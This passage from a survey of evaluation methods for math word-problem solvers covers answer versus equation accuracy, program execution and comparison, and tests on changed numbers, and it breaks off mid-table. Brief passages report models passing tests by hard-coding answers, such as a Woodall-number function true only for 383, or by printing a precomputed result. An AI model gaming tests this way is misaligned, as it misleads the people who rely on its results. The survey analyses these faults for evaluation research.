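Merging equivalent templates also helped with training. When Upadhyay and Chang added Alg514 to the DRAW-1K training data without merging them, solution accuracy on DRAW-1K fell from 52.0% to 32.5%. With the templates merged, it rose to 60.5%. They suspect that the two datasets contain the same relations written in different styles, which the solver had to learn as separate templates.

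### Error or variety?

Later researchers interpreted the gap between correct answers and matching equations differently. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Expression Syntax Information Bottleneck for Math Word Problems*, count an expression as accurate only if it exactly matches the reference. They subtract expression accuracy from answer accuracy and call the difference "diversity", assuming that any expression with the right value is a valid solution. *Learning by Applying* (2023) reports only answer accuracy because a problem may have many correct expressions.

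The difference Xiong and colleagues measure must include both sound alternatives and false positives, so a solver could raise its diversity score by reaching more answers through faulty reasoning. In *LogicSolver*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2022) separated the two by listing as many reasonable expressions as they could for each of 1,000 test problems. They also matched each number in an expression to the number in the text it came from.

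One of their problems shows why the source of each number matters even in a single division. A rope 2 decimeters long goes around a table exactly 2 times, and the problem is to find the table's perimeter. The correct expression divides the rope's length by the number of turns. A solver that divides the length by a constant 2 also gets the correct answer, 1 decimeter, but ignores the number of turns.

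Their strongest baseline, an existing solver that they rebuilt around the language model BERT, got the right answer on 80.3% of the problems and gave an expression on the lists for 76.8%. Their new solver, LogicSolver, got the right answer on 82.4% and gave a listed expression for 79.7%. False positives, meaning right answers from unsound expressions, therefore made up at most 3.5% of problems for the baseline and 2.7% for LogicSolver, and less if the lists missed some sound expressions.

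### The same checks on optimization models

These questions arise again, in a more complicated form, when language models formulate optimization problems. Given a description of a delivery network, for example, a model writes the equations and inequalities that a plan must satisfy and an objective to minimize or maximize. A solver then finds the best plan. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) distinguishes evaluations that compare only the final objective value from those that compare the whole formulation.

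Inequalities create new ways for a wrong formulation to reach the right value. *OptArgus* (2026) gives the example of an "exactly two" requirement written as "at most two". If the best plan uses two anyway, the value doesn't change. Omitting a cost that happens to be zero doesn't change it either.

It may be rare for recent systems to reach a correct numerical result with a formulation or code that is unfaithful to the problem. A manual inspection in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) found 4 such cases out of 359 (1.1%).

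Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, compare formulations with a program similar to Upadhyay and Chang's algorithm. The program tries to match the variables of the generated formulation with those of the reference. It then tests separately whether the two allow the same plans, rank them in the same order and have the same best value. It produces proofs in exact arithmetic that a second program can check, rather than trying random numbers.

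GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B each attempted 173 problems in two wordings. They produced 334, 156 and 196 usable formulations respectively, of which 49, 35 and 25 provably differed from the reference in at least one respect. Running is therefore not enough to show that a formulation matches the reference. The results give no evidence that matching values are misleading, since a baseline that compared only the best values had no false acceptances.

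Requiring proof leaves many comparisons undecided. Even after the program had matched the variables, it could determine in only 35% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, whether the two formulations allowed the same plans. Upadhyay and Chang's test always produces an answer, but it works only for small systems of linear equations and has a tiny chance of being wrong.

### Correct equations without the question

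Even a correct derivation doesn't show that the solver understood the problem. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) trained solvers on complete problems, then tested them on problems with the question removed, leaving only the story. The table shows the accuracy of the best solver, Graph2Tree, which used word representations from the language model RoBERTa. MAWPS and ASDiv-A are older collections of elementary problems.

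| Test set | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7% | 77.7% |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| SVAMP | 43.8% | 30.8% |

Always choosing the most common template would have scored only 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A, so the solver was getting a lot of information from the story alone.

Some of this is legitimate guessing. If a story says that Jack had 8 pens and gave 3 away, most people would expect a question about how many he has left. But if the story adds that Mary had 5 pens and received Jack's 3, the question could just as well be about her. A solver that writes 8 − 3 without seeing the question, and takes both numbers from the right places, passes every check described so far whenever the question is about Jack.

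Patel and colleagues found stronger evidence of shortcuts in a model that had no information about word order but still solved 77.9% of MAWPS. In one problem, John delivers 3 letters to every house and visits 8 houses. The model focused entirely on the word "every" and correctly multiplied 3 by 8. When the problem instead gave 24 letters in total and asked for the number of houses, the model again focused on "every" and multiplied 3 by 24. Patel and colleagues note that a solver can score well on these datasets by working this way, though other solvers don't necessarily do so.

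SVAMP is a set of 1,000 problems designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts such as ignoring the question. The problems are variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A, with changes such as a different question or an added irrelevant number. The best solver's accuracy dropped to 43.8%, although the problems need no more than two operations. With the question removed, the solver still kept about 70% of that score, compared with 78% of its score on ASDiv-A and 88% on MAWPS, so SVAMP made it harder to answer from the story alone but didn't prevent it.

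A more recent test also hides part of the problem, but it looks for memorized text. A model is given the start of a benchmark problem and has to write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem's words, reproduced the exact ending of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems.

Anand measured how often this test falsely detects memorization, using seven open models and problems from the 2026 AIME, which took place after all seven models had been trained. Given the first 60% of a problem's words, no model reproduced the ending exactly. Given 80%, the models did so in 6.2% of cases, because the missing part was often a stock phrase such as "Find m+n". The test can also miss memorization. Models trained further from Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no sign of remembering the many problems that the original had reproduced.

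### What equations leave out

An equation gives a relation between quantities but not the reason it holds. In a problem from Kushman and colleagues, 278 people enter an amusement park, and the question is how many are children and how many are adults. The equation x + y = 278 is correct only because every visitor is either a child or an adult, and nobody is both. A derivation records that 278 came from the number of visitors, but it doesn't include this assumption.

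Yang and colleagues tried to add the missing reasons by labeling each operation in 11,495 problems with a formula in words, chosen from a list of 210. For a plaque in the shape of a parallelogram, the expression 180·0.5·1.2 contains two multiplications, one labeled "parallelogram area = bottom * height" and the other "cost = price * quantity". Another problem asks for the distance between neighboring trees when 4 trees stand along a 30-meter road, with one at each end. The answer is 30/(4 − 1). The 1 is not in the problem's text but comes from the rule in the label, that there is one fewer gap than there are trees.

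The labels revealed further errors. The BERT baseline produced an acceptable expression for 76.8% of the problems, but all the labels were also right for only 66.5%. LogicSolver, which Yang and colleagues designed for the task, reached 79.7% and 76.0%. But a correct label is limited evidence of reasoning, because a separate part of the system chooses it after the expression is finished. Many basic operations are also labelled only "common-sense step", which doesn't explain much.

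Equations also leave out the order of the work. Amini and colleagues contrast simultaneous equations with the programs in MathQA, in which each step builds on an earlier one. A system of equations gives the conditions the unknowns must satisfy, and the solver finds their values by its own method, so a grader has no intermediate steps to check.

Some reasoning isn't algebra. If 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each, the equation x = 130/40 gives 3.25, but the answer is 4 because the number of buses must be rounded up to a whole number. In harder problems, a solution may split into cases, show that no other case is possible, or prove that a number with some property cannot exist. An equation can state the result of such an argument, but a grader with only the equation cannot check whether the argument was sound.

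## Programs: running them and comparing them with a reference

A grader can run a program and inspect its intermediate results, which a system of equations does not provide. The grader can also compare the program with a reference program. Running the program is easier but misses more faults. Comparing it with a reference catches some of those faults but also rejects some sound solutions.

### Operation lists and Python programs

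Datasets use two kinds of program. Each step in an operation list applies one operation from a small, fixed set to its inputs. A Python program can use the whole language, including loops and conditions, and can call algebra software.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* gives a MathQA problem in both forms. Two people start walking toward each other at 4 pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour, from 15 km apart, and the question is when they meet. The operation list is

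```
add(n1, n2) | divide(n3, #0) | add(n0, #1)
```

The labels n0 to n3 stand for the problem's numbers in order of appearance, which are 4, 2, 3 and 15. The labels #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first and second steps. The speeds add up to 5 km per hour, so the walk takes 3 hours and the two people meet at 7. After assigning the four numbers, the Python version has one line per step:

```python
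t0 = n1 + n2
t1 = n3 / t0
answer = n0 + t1
```

MathQA's 58 operations range from addition to formulas such as the area of a circle. Each input must be a number from the problem, a predefined constant such as π, or an earlier result. These restrictions make the lists of operations easy to check but limit what they can express. For example, no operation finds the factors of a number, so MathQA's notation has no good way to answer "How many different positive integers are factors of 25?", which a short Python loop can answer. Amini and colleagues attributed a quarter of the errors in a sample of 50 to such limits in the notation.

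*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses an even smaller set of ten operations. Six are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentiation and a test of which number is greater. The other four return the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row. Eleven finance professionals wrote the dataset's 8,281 questions about companies' earnings reports, along with a program for each. About 59% of the programs have only one step. Much of the difficulty is in finding the right numbers, because each question's text and table average nearly 700 words and symbols in total.

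In late 2022, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) and *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model could write Python solutions without special training. Both teams gave a model a few example problems with programs and asked it to write a program for a new problem. Python then ran the program to get the answer. They mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.

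Both teams also chose variable names that described the quantities. The names don't affect what Python computes, but they helped the model write correct programs. In Chen, Ma and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, Codex solved 71.6% of the problems with descriptive names and 60.2% when the names were a, b and c. When it had to write a single equation instead of a series of steps, it solved 45.8%.

### What running a program establishes

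If a program returns a number, the grader can tell that Python could parse it, that it finished, and that its arithmetic is right apart from small rounding errors in decimals. A program with a loop may never finish, so the grader needs a time limit. It also needs a restricted environment, because generated code can do damage such as deleting files. Chen, Ma and colleagues blocked programs from importing additional modules for this reason.

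Running a program gets the arithmetic right, which was a large advantage for the models of 2022. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it wrote explanations, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, its explanations of the original and altered problems were nearly identical, so the main difficulty was the calculation. The advantage is smaller for better models. On the original GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 97.2% with programs and 92.0% with explanations.

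A grader can also inspect a program's intermediate values. In the pens problem, it can print `packs * pens_per_pack` and see that Mia bought 16 pens. Simple rules can catch impossible values, such as a negative number of pens or a fraction of a bus.

Such rules are useful because a program can run without errors and still make no sense. In *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and Yu (2022) show what three models wrote for a question about the dividend rate on $60 million of preferred stock. The annual dividends were $3 million, so the correct program is divide(3, 60), which gives 5%. One model wrote this program. Another wrote divide(60, 60), which gives 100%, and the third added 60 to 60 and divided by 2, which gives 60.

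Crashes also become rarer as models improve. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* tested models of different sizes on short programming tasks. Over 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results.

### Faults that running misses

Each of the following lines prints 8 if it replaces the last line of the pens program.

| Last line | Fault |
|---|---|
| `print(given_away)` | Wrong variable: Mia happens to keep as many pens as she gives away |
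| `print(packs + pens_per_pack)` | Wrong formula |
| `print(8)` | Hard-coded answer, with no calculation |
| `print(packs * pens_per_pack - given_away)  # add the pens she gives away` | The comment contradicts the code |

The first two faults are common in programs that get wrong answers. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers from Codex's programs on TAT-QA, another set of questions about financial reports. The program gave a variable the wrong value in 47% of them, used the wrong formula in 33%, and did both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be actually correct. Comparing final answers catches these mistakes only when they make the result wrong.

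In the extreme case, a program passes its tests by hard-coding the answers. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* describes a task in which the model had to write a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, which have the form n·2ⁿ − 1. The prompt included three tests, which required the function to return true for 383 and false for 254 and 200. The model's function returned true for 383 and false for everything else. Such hard-coding was rare, but other solutions that worked only for the given tests were more common. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model solved 33 according to the original tests and 29 after the researchers added harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

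A math problem is a weaker test than these tasks because it has only one set of numbers and one reference answer. A model normally can't see that answer, but it can work it out some other way and then write a program that just prints it, such as `print(8)`. Running the program on changed numbers would expose this.

MathQA's annotation software had a rule against programs that don't use the problem's numbers. Such a rule would have limited value here, because `print(8)` would satisfy it by using the number of pens Mia gives away.

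A model can reason in comments instead of code. Gao and colleagues had the model write its natural-language steps as comments, which Python ignores, next to the code for each step. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave Codex instructions but no examples, it sometimes did all its reasoning in comments. They discouraged this by lowering the probability of the # character, which starts a comment. If a model works out the answer in comments and then prints it, the program is a natural-language explanation, and running it doesn't check any of the reasoning.

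The model can also make important choices before the first calculation. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the vegetables in a list of someone's belongings that includes potatoes, chairs and fridges. The program lists the vegetables with their quantities and adds these up. Running it in Python checks the addition, but not the model's choice of which objects count as vegetables.

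Other decisions come after the last calculation. Chen, Ma and colleagues describe a problem in which a program finds that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 am. After the program finishes, the model reasons in words to convert this to a time of day, 1:03 pm.

### Comparing a program with a reference

Two programs can do the same thing with little text in common. For a problem about picking 45 pears and 11 pears, Mishra and colleagues show two Python solutions from Līla, one that defines a function and one that just adds the numbers. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* compared generated programs with reference programs using a score that counts shared sequences of words. The score predicted poorly whether a program worked, partly because renaming variables lowers it without affecting the result.

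A better method is to compare what the programs compute. No algorithm can decide for every pair of Python programs whether they are equivalent. Equivalence is much easier to check for lists of basic arithmetic operations, because each list can be written as a formula.

Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore score FinQA solutions in two ways. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the predicted program gives the reference answer. Program accuracy is the share for which the predicted program is equivalent to the reference program. To test equivalence, the grader replaces the inputs of both programs with symbols and checks whether the resulting formulas are mathematically equal. Their example is

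```
add(a1, a2), add(a3, a4), subtract(#0, #1)
add(a4, a3), add(a1, a2), subtract(#1, #0)
```

Both programs compute (a1 + a2) − (a3 + a4), although the steps are in a different order.

The method also accepts the alternative solution to the pens problem, in which 8 pens are 2 packs and Mia keeps the other 2. In FinQA's notation, the reference program and the alternative are

```
multiply(4, 4), subtract(#0, 8)
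divide(8, 4), subtract(4, #0), multiply(#1, 4)
```

The second program computes 4·(4 − 8/4). A grader that compares the programs' text would reject it. If a is the number of packs, b the pens per pack and c the pens given away, the two programs' formulas are a·b − c and (a − c/b)·b. These are equal, so the algebraic comparison accepts the second program. It rejects the wrong formula from the table, which becomes a + b, and the wrong variable, which becomes c.

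The result can depend on how the grader assigns symbols to equal numbers. Like plain equations, FinQA programs contain the numbers themselves, so multiply(4, 4) doesn't show which 4 is which. If the grader gives both the symbol a, the reference formula becomes a·a − c, and a solver that multiplied the number of packs by itself would pass. MathQA's labels, such as n0 and n1, avoid this problem because, like an alignment, they show which number in the problem each operand refers to.

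One of Chen, Chen and colleagues' own examples shows that this matters in practice. A company's non-vested shares fell from 762 to 713, and the average value per share was 42 in both years. The question asks for the percentage change in total value. The reference program multiplies each number of shares by 42 and then computes the change. The model's program ignored the value per share and computed

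(713 − 762)/762

The 42 cancels out, so both programs give a fall of 6.4% and execution accuracy counts the model's program as correct. Program accuracy also counts it as correct if both 42s get the same symbol, which then cancels in the algebra, but not if they get different symbols. The paper doesn't specify which rule applies, but it lists the program as an error. A person who noticed that the value hadn't changed could reasonably leave it out, so a grader can't tell from the program alone whether the reasoning was faulty.

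### What the two scores show

According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, execution accuracy tends to overestimate performance because a model sometimes gets the right answer by chance. Program accuracy tends to produce false negatives because some questions have several correct programs. Redundant numbers are one cause, as with derivations. If a report gives a company's revenue for two years and also the increase, a correct program can use the stated increase or subtract one revenue from the other.

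The table shows the paper's results as percentages of questions. FinQANet, the paper's own system, retrieves relevant sentences and table rows, then writes a program. Its versions differ in the language model they build on.

| Solver | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, then an answer without a program | 0.30 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Simple text search, then one division | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
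| Retriever + Seq2seq | 19.71 | 18.38 | 1.33 |
| Longformer, reading the whole report | 21.90 | 20.48 | 1.42 |
| Retriever + NeRd | 48.57 | 46.76 | 1.81 |
| FinQANet (BERT-base) | 50.00 | 48.00 | 2.00 |
| FinQANet (FinBert) | 50.10 | 47.52 | 2.58 |
| FinQANet (BERT-large) | 53.52 | 51.62 | 1.90 |
| FinQANet (RoBERTa-base) | 56.10 | 54.38 | 1.72 |
| FinQANet (RoBERTa-large) | 61.24 | 58.86 | 2.38 |
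| FinQANet (RoBERTa-large), given the right facts | 70.00 | 68.76 | 1.24 |
| Crowd workers | 50.68 | 48.17 | 2.51 |
| Finance experts | 91.16 | 87.49 | 3.67 |

As with equations, the difference between the two scores includes both false positives and sound alternatives. It is 2.4 points for the best model that had to find the facts itself and 3.7 points for the experts, or about 4% of correct answers in each case. Experts probably rarely reach a correct answer by luck, so most of their difference presumably comes from sound alternatives. The scores alone can't rule out the same cause for the model's difference. The expert figures are imprecise because they come from two people who each answered 200 questions.

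A later dataset suggests that program accuracy can penalize people more than models. *CONVFINQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns FinQA questions into conversations in which later questions may depend on earlier ones. Experts scored 89.44% on execution accuracy and 86.34% on program accuracy, a difference of 3.1 points. The best model scored 68.90% and 68.24%, a difference of 0.7 points. This is probably because the model had learned to imitate the reference programs, while the experts solved the problems in their own way. About a third of the questions ask only for a number in the report, which leaves little room for alternative programs, but the model's difference was still only 0.9 points on the rest.

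The difference is sometimes larger for models. Zhang and colleagues won a 2022 competition on FinQA with a system that took a vote among programs from several models. Its execution accuracy was 71.93% and its program accuracy was 67.03%. Without reading the programs, one can't tell how many of the extra correct answers came from valid programs that differ from the reference.

### Running programs to audit a dataset

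Running a dataset's own programs is an easy way to look for mistakes in it. If a program's result doesn't match the stored answer, at least one of the two is wrong, or the question is ambiguous.

MathQA seemed well protected against such mismatches. Crowd workers built each program by choosing operations and inputs from menus, and the software calculated the result after every step. It accepted a program only if it used some of the problem's numbers and its result was very close to the reference answer. At least two out of three other workers then had to agree that the program fit the problem. Amini and colleagues report a validation accuracy of 94.64%. Experts who reviewed 500 annotations considered 92% valid.

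Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found many more problems when they ran MathQA's programs. In *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, they converted seven math datasets to a common format for training models to use a calculator. They could parse and evaluate over 99.7% of MathQA's programs, but lost about 30% of the examples when they required the result to be within 5% of the correct option. They note that this contradicts a claim on MathQA's website that the programs are guaranteed to produce the correct option, and they attribute most of the mismatches to the dataset itself. After similar checks, they kept over 97% of Ape210K, a much larger dataset of equations.

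*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* grades MathQA-Python programs by running them, so it keeps only the problems whose reference program gives the stated answer, which leaves 23,914. The paper says this removed 45% of the problems, but MathQA has about 37,000, so keeping 23,914 would mean removing about 36%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

One possible cause of the mismatches is that Amini and colleagues copied programs to similar problems. When two problems differed by only a few words, they replaced the numbers with placeholders and used the same program for both. But a few words can change a problem's meaning, for example by turning "more" into "less". A copied program could also be right while the stored answer was wrong, because the problems came from AQuA-RAT, whose crowd workers had sometimes changed a problem's numbers without updating its solution.

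The tolerance also affects how many examples an audit rejects. One MathQA problem asks how long a 110-meter train traveling at 72 km per hour takes to cross a 132-meter bridge. The answer is 242 meters divided by 20 meters per second, or 12.1 seconds. Amini and colleagues show a program from their solver that needlessly rounds this down to 12. They count it as correct, since the solver chooses the multiple-choice option closest to its result. A tolerance of 5% or 1% would accept 12 as a match for 12.1, but 0.2% would reject it.

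A program that gives the right answer isn't necessarily sound. To make annotation easier, Amini and colleagues tried showing workers the final answer or an explanation, but abandoned the idea because workers mostly used these to build a program that gave the right answer, without reading the problem. They also tried generating programs automatically from the numbers in AQuA-RAT's explanations, but people judged only 61% of these valid. The explanations often left out numbers or operations that a complete program needs. MathQA doesn't include the automatically generated programs.

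An audit of this kind also depends on the answer and the program having separate origins. In some datasets, the reference answer is the output of the reference program, so the two always agree and running the program can't reveal a mistake. People then have to check the questions and programs by hand. Tang, E and colleagues (2025) did this in *FinanceReasoning* for four financial datasets with Python solutions. Of the 795 questions in CodeFinQA, they clarified 58 and corrected the answers to 55. One kind of ambiguous question asked for "the range" of some values, which could mean the lowest and highest values or the difference between them.

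They also tightened the tolerance on CodeFinQA from 1% to 0.2%. Even so, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.88% to 87.42%. Even if the model had failed all 113 revised questions before and solved them all afterward, they would account for at most 14 of these 27 points. Most of the rest probably came from clearer instructions about units, signs, percentages and decimal places. A sound program can be marked wrong if it returns 0.05 and the grader expects 5.

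The corrections also changed comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't have DeepSeek-R1's special training in reasoning, scored 0.9 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the original CodeFinQA but 2.0 points lower on the corrected version. On FinanceMath, another of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1's lead grew from 12.5 to 24 points.

### When a search replaces an argument

In recent systems, a model often writes an explanation and runs Python code as needed. As a result, the code can be correct and still not justify the answer, which is rare in elementary word problems.

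A program that tests only some cases can miss an exception. For every whole number n from 0 to 39, n² + n + 41 is prime, so a program that tested only these values would find no exceptions. But for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41². A search can prove a claim if it covers every case, such as all 900 three-digit numbers. If there are infinitely many cases, the solution also needs an argument that the cases outside the search can't change the answer. Running the program doesn't show whether the solution includes this argument.

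In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied how often models leave out such arguments. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python useful but not sufficient. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted 1,000 of these with and without the ability to run code. The table shows the averages. The last three rows cover only solutions with correct final answers.

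| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in which a model judge preferred the solution | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a model trained to rate each step | 76.7 | 71.1 |

Code improved the answers, by as much as 19.3 points for o4-mini, but the reasoning scored slightly worse on average. The more often a model ran code, the worse its solutions tended to do compared with those written without code. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues manually checked solutions that their measures had flagged as high risk and found that about 55% used code in place of necessary reasoning. This figure applies only to the flagged solutions, so the share among all correct answers may be much lower.

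The evidence that code caused the weaker reasoning is mixed. The judge, GPT-5, preferred the solutions with code for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Models with code also solved more problems, and the additional ones may have been harder to explain well. Models may also run code more often when a problem is difficult. Like program accuracy, the measure of missing steps penalizes a sound solution that takes a different route from the reference. Even without code, the models' correct solutions lacked nearly half of the reference steps. The step scores are also hard to interpret, since GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0 without code, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, scored 57.5.

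## Running the same solution on changed numbers

A faulty method that gives the right answer for one set of numbers will usually give a wrong answer for another. A grader can therefore test a method by changing the numbers in the problem and checking whether the method still gives the right answer. In a Python program, the grader only has to change the values in the lines that set the variables. With an equation such as 4·4 − 8, the grader must first match each number to the one it came from in the problem, because otherwise nobody can tell which 4 to change.

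### The pens problem with other numbers

Let p be the number of pens in a pack, n the number of packs and g the number of pens Mia gives away. The correct answer is pn − g. The table compares this method with four faulty ones.

| Method | p = 4, n = 4, g = 8 | p = 4, n = 5, g = 8 | p = 3, n = 6, g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pn − g (correct) | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| p + n | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| g | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| g + p − n | 8 | 7 | 6 |
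| gp/n | 8 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

All five methods give 8 for the original problem. If Mia buys five packs instead of four, she has 12 pens left, and all four faulty methods give the wrong answer. The numbers in the last column are a poor test, because two of the faulty methods, p + n and g, also give the correct answer, 9.

Such coincidences are rare with random numbers. For any given p and n, the method p + n gives the right answer for at most one value of g. With 6 pens per pack and 7 packs, Mia can give away anywhere from 1 to 41 pens and still have some left, but p + n gives the right answer only if she gives away 29. Upadhyay and Chang's random-number test for equivalent templates relies on the same fact.

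A second test on changed numbers makes a match much better evidence of sound reasoning. In the earlier case, 31% of the matching solutions were faulty. If the grader also requires a match on one changed version, and a faulty solution's chance of matching there is independent of its first match, that share falls to about 2%.

Tests on changed numbers aren't always independent. A program for the bus problem might divide the number of pupils by the number of seats per bus without rounding up. If the new numbers always divide evenly, the program will pass every test despite the mistake.

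Valid alternative solutions, such as counting Mia's pens in packs, still pass. The check also works on Python programs with loops, which are often impossible to compare using algebra. But the grader needs the right answers for the new numbers, usually from a reference program.

### Earlier uses in semantic parsing

Researchers in semantic parsing, which turns sentences into programs or database queries, faced the same problem before large language models. They often trained a parser on sentences and results without any programs, so a wrong program with the right result looked like a success.

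The problem was especially bad in NLVR, a dataset of statements about simple images, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall." The only possible results are true and false, so a random program is right half the time. Each statement comes with four images. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2018) counted a program as correct only if it gave the right result for all four, which cut the chance of a lucky match from 1/2 to 1/16.

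This check wasn't enough on its own. About 60 of every 1,000 random programs still pass it. Goldman and colleagues report that the basic training method failed because sound programs were hard to find and programs that passed by chance were still a problem. They reached 82.5% accuracy after adding a small set of hand-written sentence patterns with matching program patterns.

The four images also allow a stricter score, consistency, which is the share of statements a parser gets right for all four images. Accuracy is the share of statement–image pairs it gets right. The best parser in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) had an accuracy of 89.5% and a consistency of 74.0% on NLVR's hidden test set.

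Varied inputs can help even when they have no reference answers. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, start with all the candidate programs that give the right results for a statement's own images. They run these programs on 80 more images, taken from similar statements, and find the most common result for each image. They then discard any program that gives the most common result on less than 80% of these images.

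The method relies on sound programs giving the same result and faulty ones giving different results. The pens problem shows why this is plausible. If the candidates are the four faulty methods and the two sound ones, adding a fifth pack gives the results 12, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 6.4, so the vote picks 12. But if most of the candidates share a mistake, the vote removes the sound programs instead.

Filtering raised consistency on NLVR slightly, from 74.0% to 75.2% for one parser and from 72.5% to 73.7% for another. Lee and colleagues' first version made the results worse, presumably because the search had found too few candidates for a useful vote.

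### Testing a model that answers in words

Nobody can run a natural-language explanation on new numbers. A grader can, however, give the model the same problem with new numbers and use a program to work out the correct answer. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *ReasonAgain*, automated this with GPT-4o in five steps:

1. GPT-4o names the quantities in a problem and writes a Python function that takes them as inputs.
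2. The function runs on the original numbers. If it crashes or doesn't return the reference answer, the problem is dropped.
3. GPT-4o proposes five new sets of numbers and rewrites the question for each.
4. The function computes a new reference answer for each version.
5. The model under test answers the new questions, and the grader compares its final answers with the new references.

Yu and colleagues kept 1,121 of 2,000 GSM8K problems and 268 of 1,000 MATH problems. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the models reasoned step by step.

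| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MATH, original | MATH, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.8 | 43.5 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 75.7 | 84.3 | 50.8 |

GPT-4o solved all the new versions of only 58.8% of the GSM8K problems it had originally solved. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models often don't understand the reasoning behind problems they answer correctly.

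Faulty reference answers explain part of these drops. Three people checked 100 cases from each dataset and found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH. Some errors came from negative values for quantities that must be positive, and others from wrong programs. If these rates hold for each full dataset, wrong references could account for up to 8 of the 18 points that GPT-4o lost on GSM8K and 17 of the 34 it lost on MATH.

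The second step only checks whether a program's answer matches the dataset's, so some wrong programs pass. In the pens problem, a function that returns p + n gives 8 for the original numbers and would pass. With five packs, it would return 9 as the number of pens Mia has left, and the grader would reject a model that correctly answers 12. The original questions don't have this problem because the program and the dataset agree on their answers. Comparing original and new questions therefore exaggerates the drop in accuracy.

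### Hand-written templates

Templates written by people give more reliable variants. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can change, then generates 50 versions of each. Every template sets conditions on its numbers, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. The team reviewed ten versions of each template by hand, as well as any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

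Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% on the 100 original problems to 79.1%, and o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. But GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions, whereas it lost 18 points on ReasonAgain's version of GSM8K. Although the two tests use different samples of problems, a gap this large suggests that much of the loss on ReasonAgain came from its variants rather than the model.

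Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, and that some of the original problems may have been in that data.

Later analyses weakened the evidence for a general drop. In a 2025 post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that several of the differences were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the assumptions of that analysis but accept that their own results would not be significant under them.

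Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8.

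Długosz and colleagues then asked those eight models to write Python functions instead of explanations. Larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy, and only one model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, still did significantly worse on the new versions, by a very narrow margin. They conclude that Phi-2's original drop probably came from arithmetic errors. In such a case, the model may choose the right operations and still get the final answer wrong.

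Other benchmarks apply the idea to harder problems. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) describes a version of MATH in which code generates both the question and the answer for 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems. One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in a randomly rearranged word are not next to each other. For a word with L letters, the answer is (L − 2)/L. The formula is wrong for a word with three E's, so even this simple problem needs conditions on its inputs.

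Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, wrote templates for three sets of competition problems and derived the answer formulas by hand. They could vary 37 of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, 24 of 30 from the 2024 AIME and 25 of 30 from the 2025 AIME, and they made up to five versions of each.

### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

The table shows some of Yao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, in percent. In the last column, a problem counts as solved only if the model gets every version right.

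| Model | Original problems | Average over versions | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
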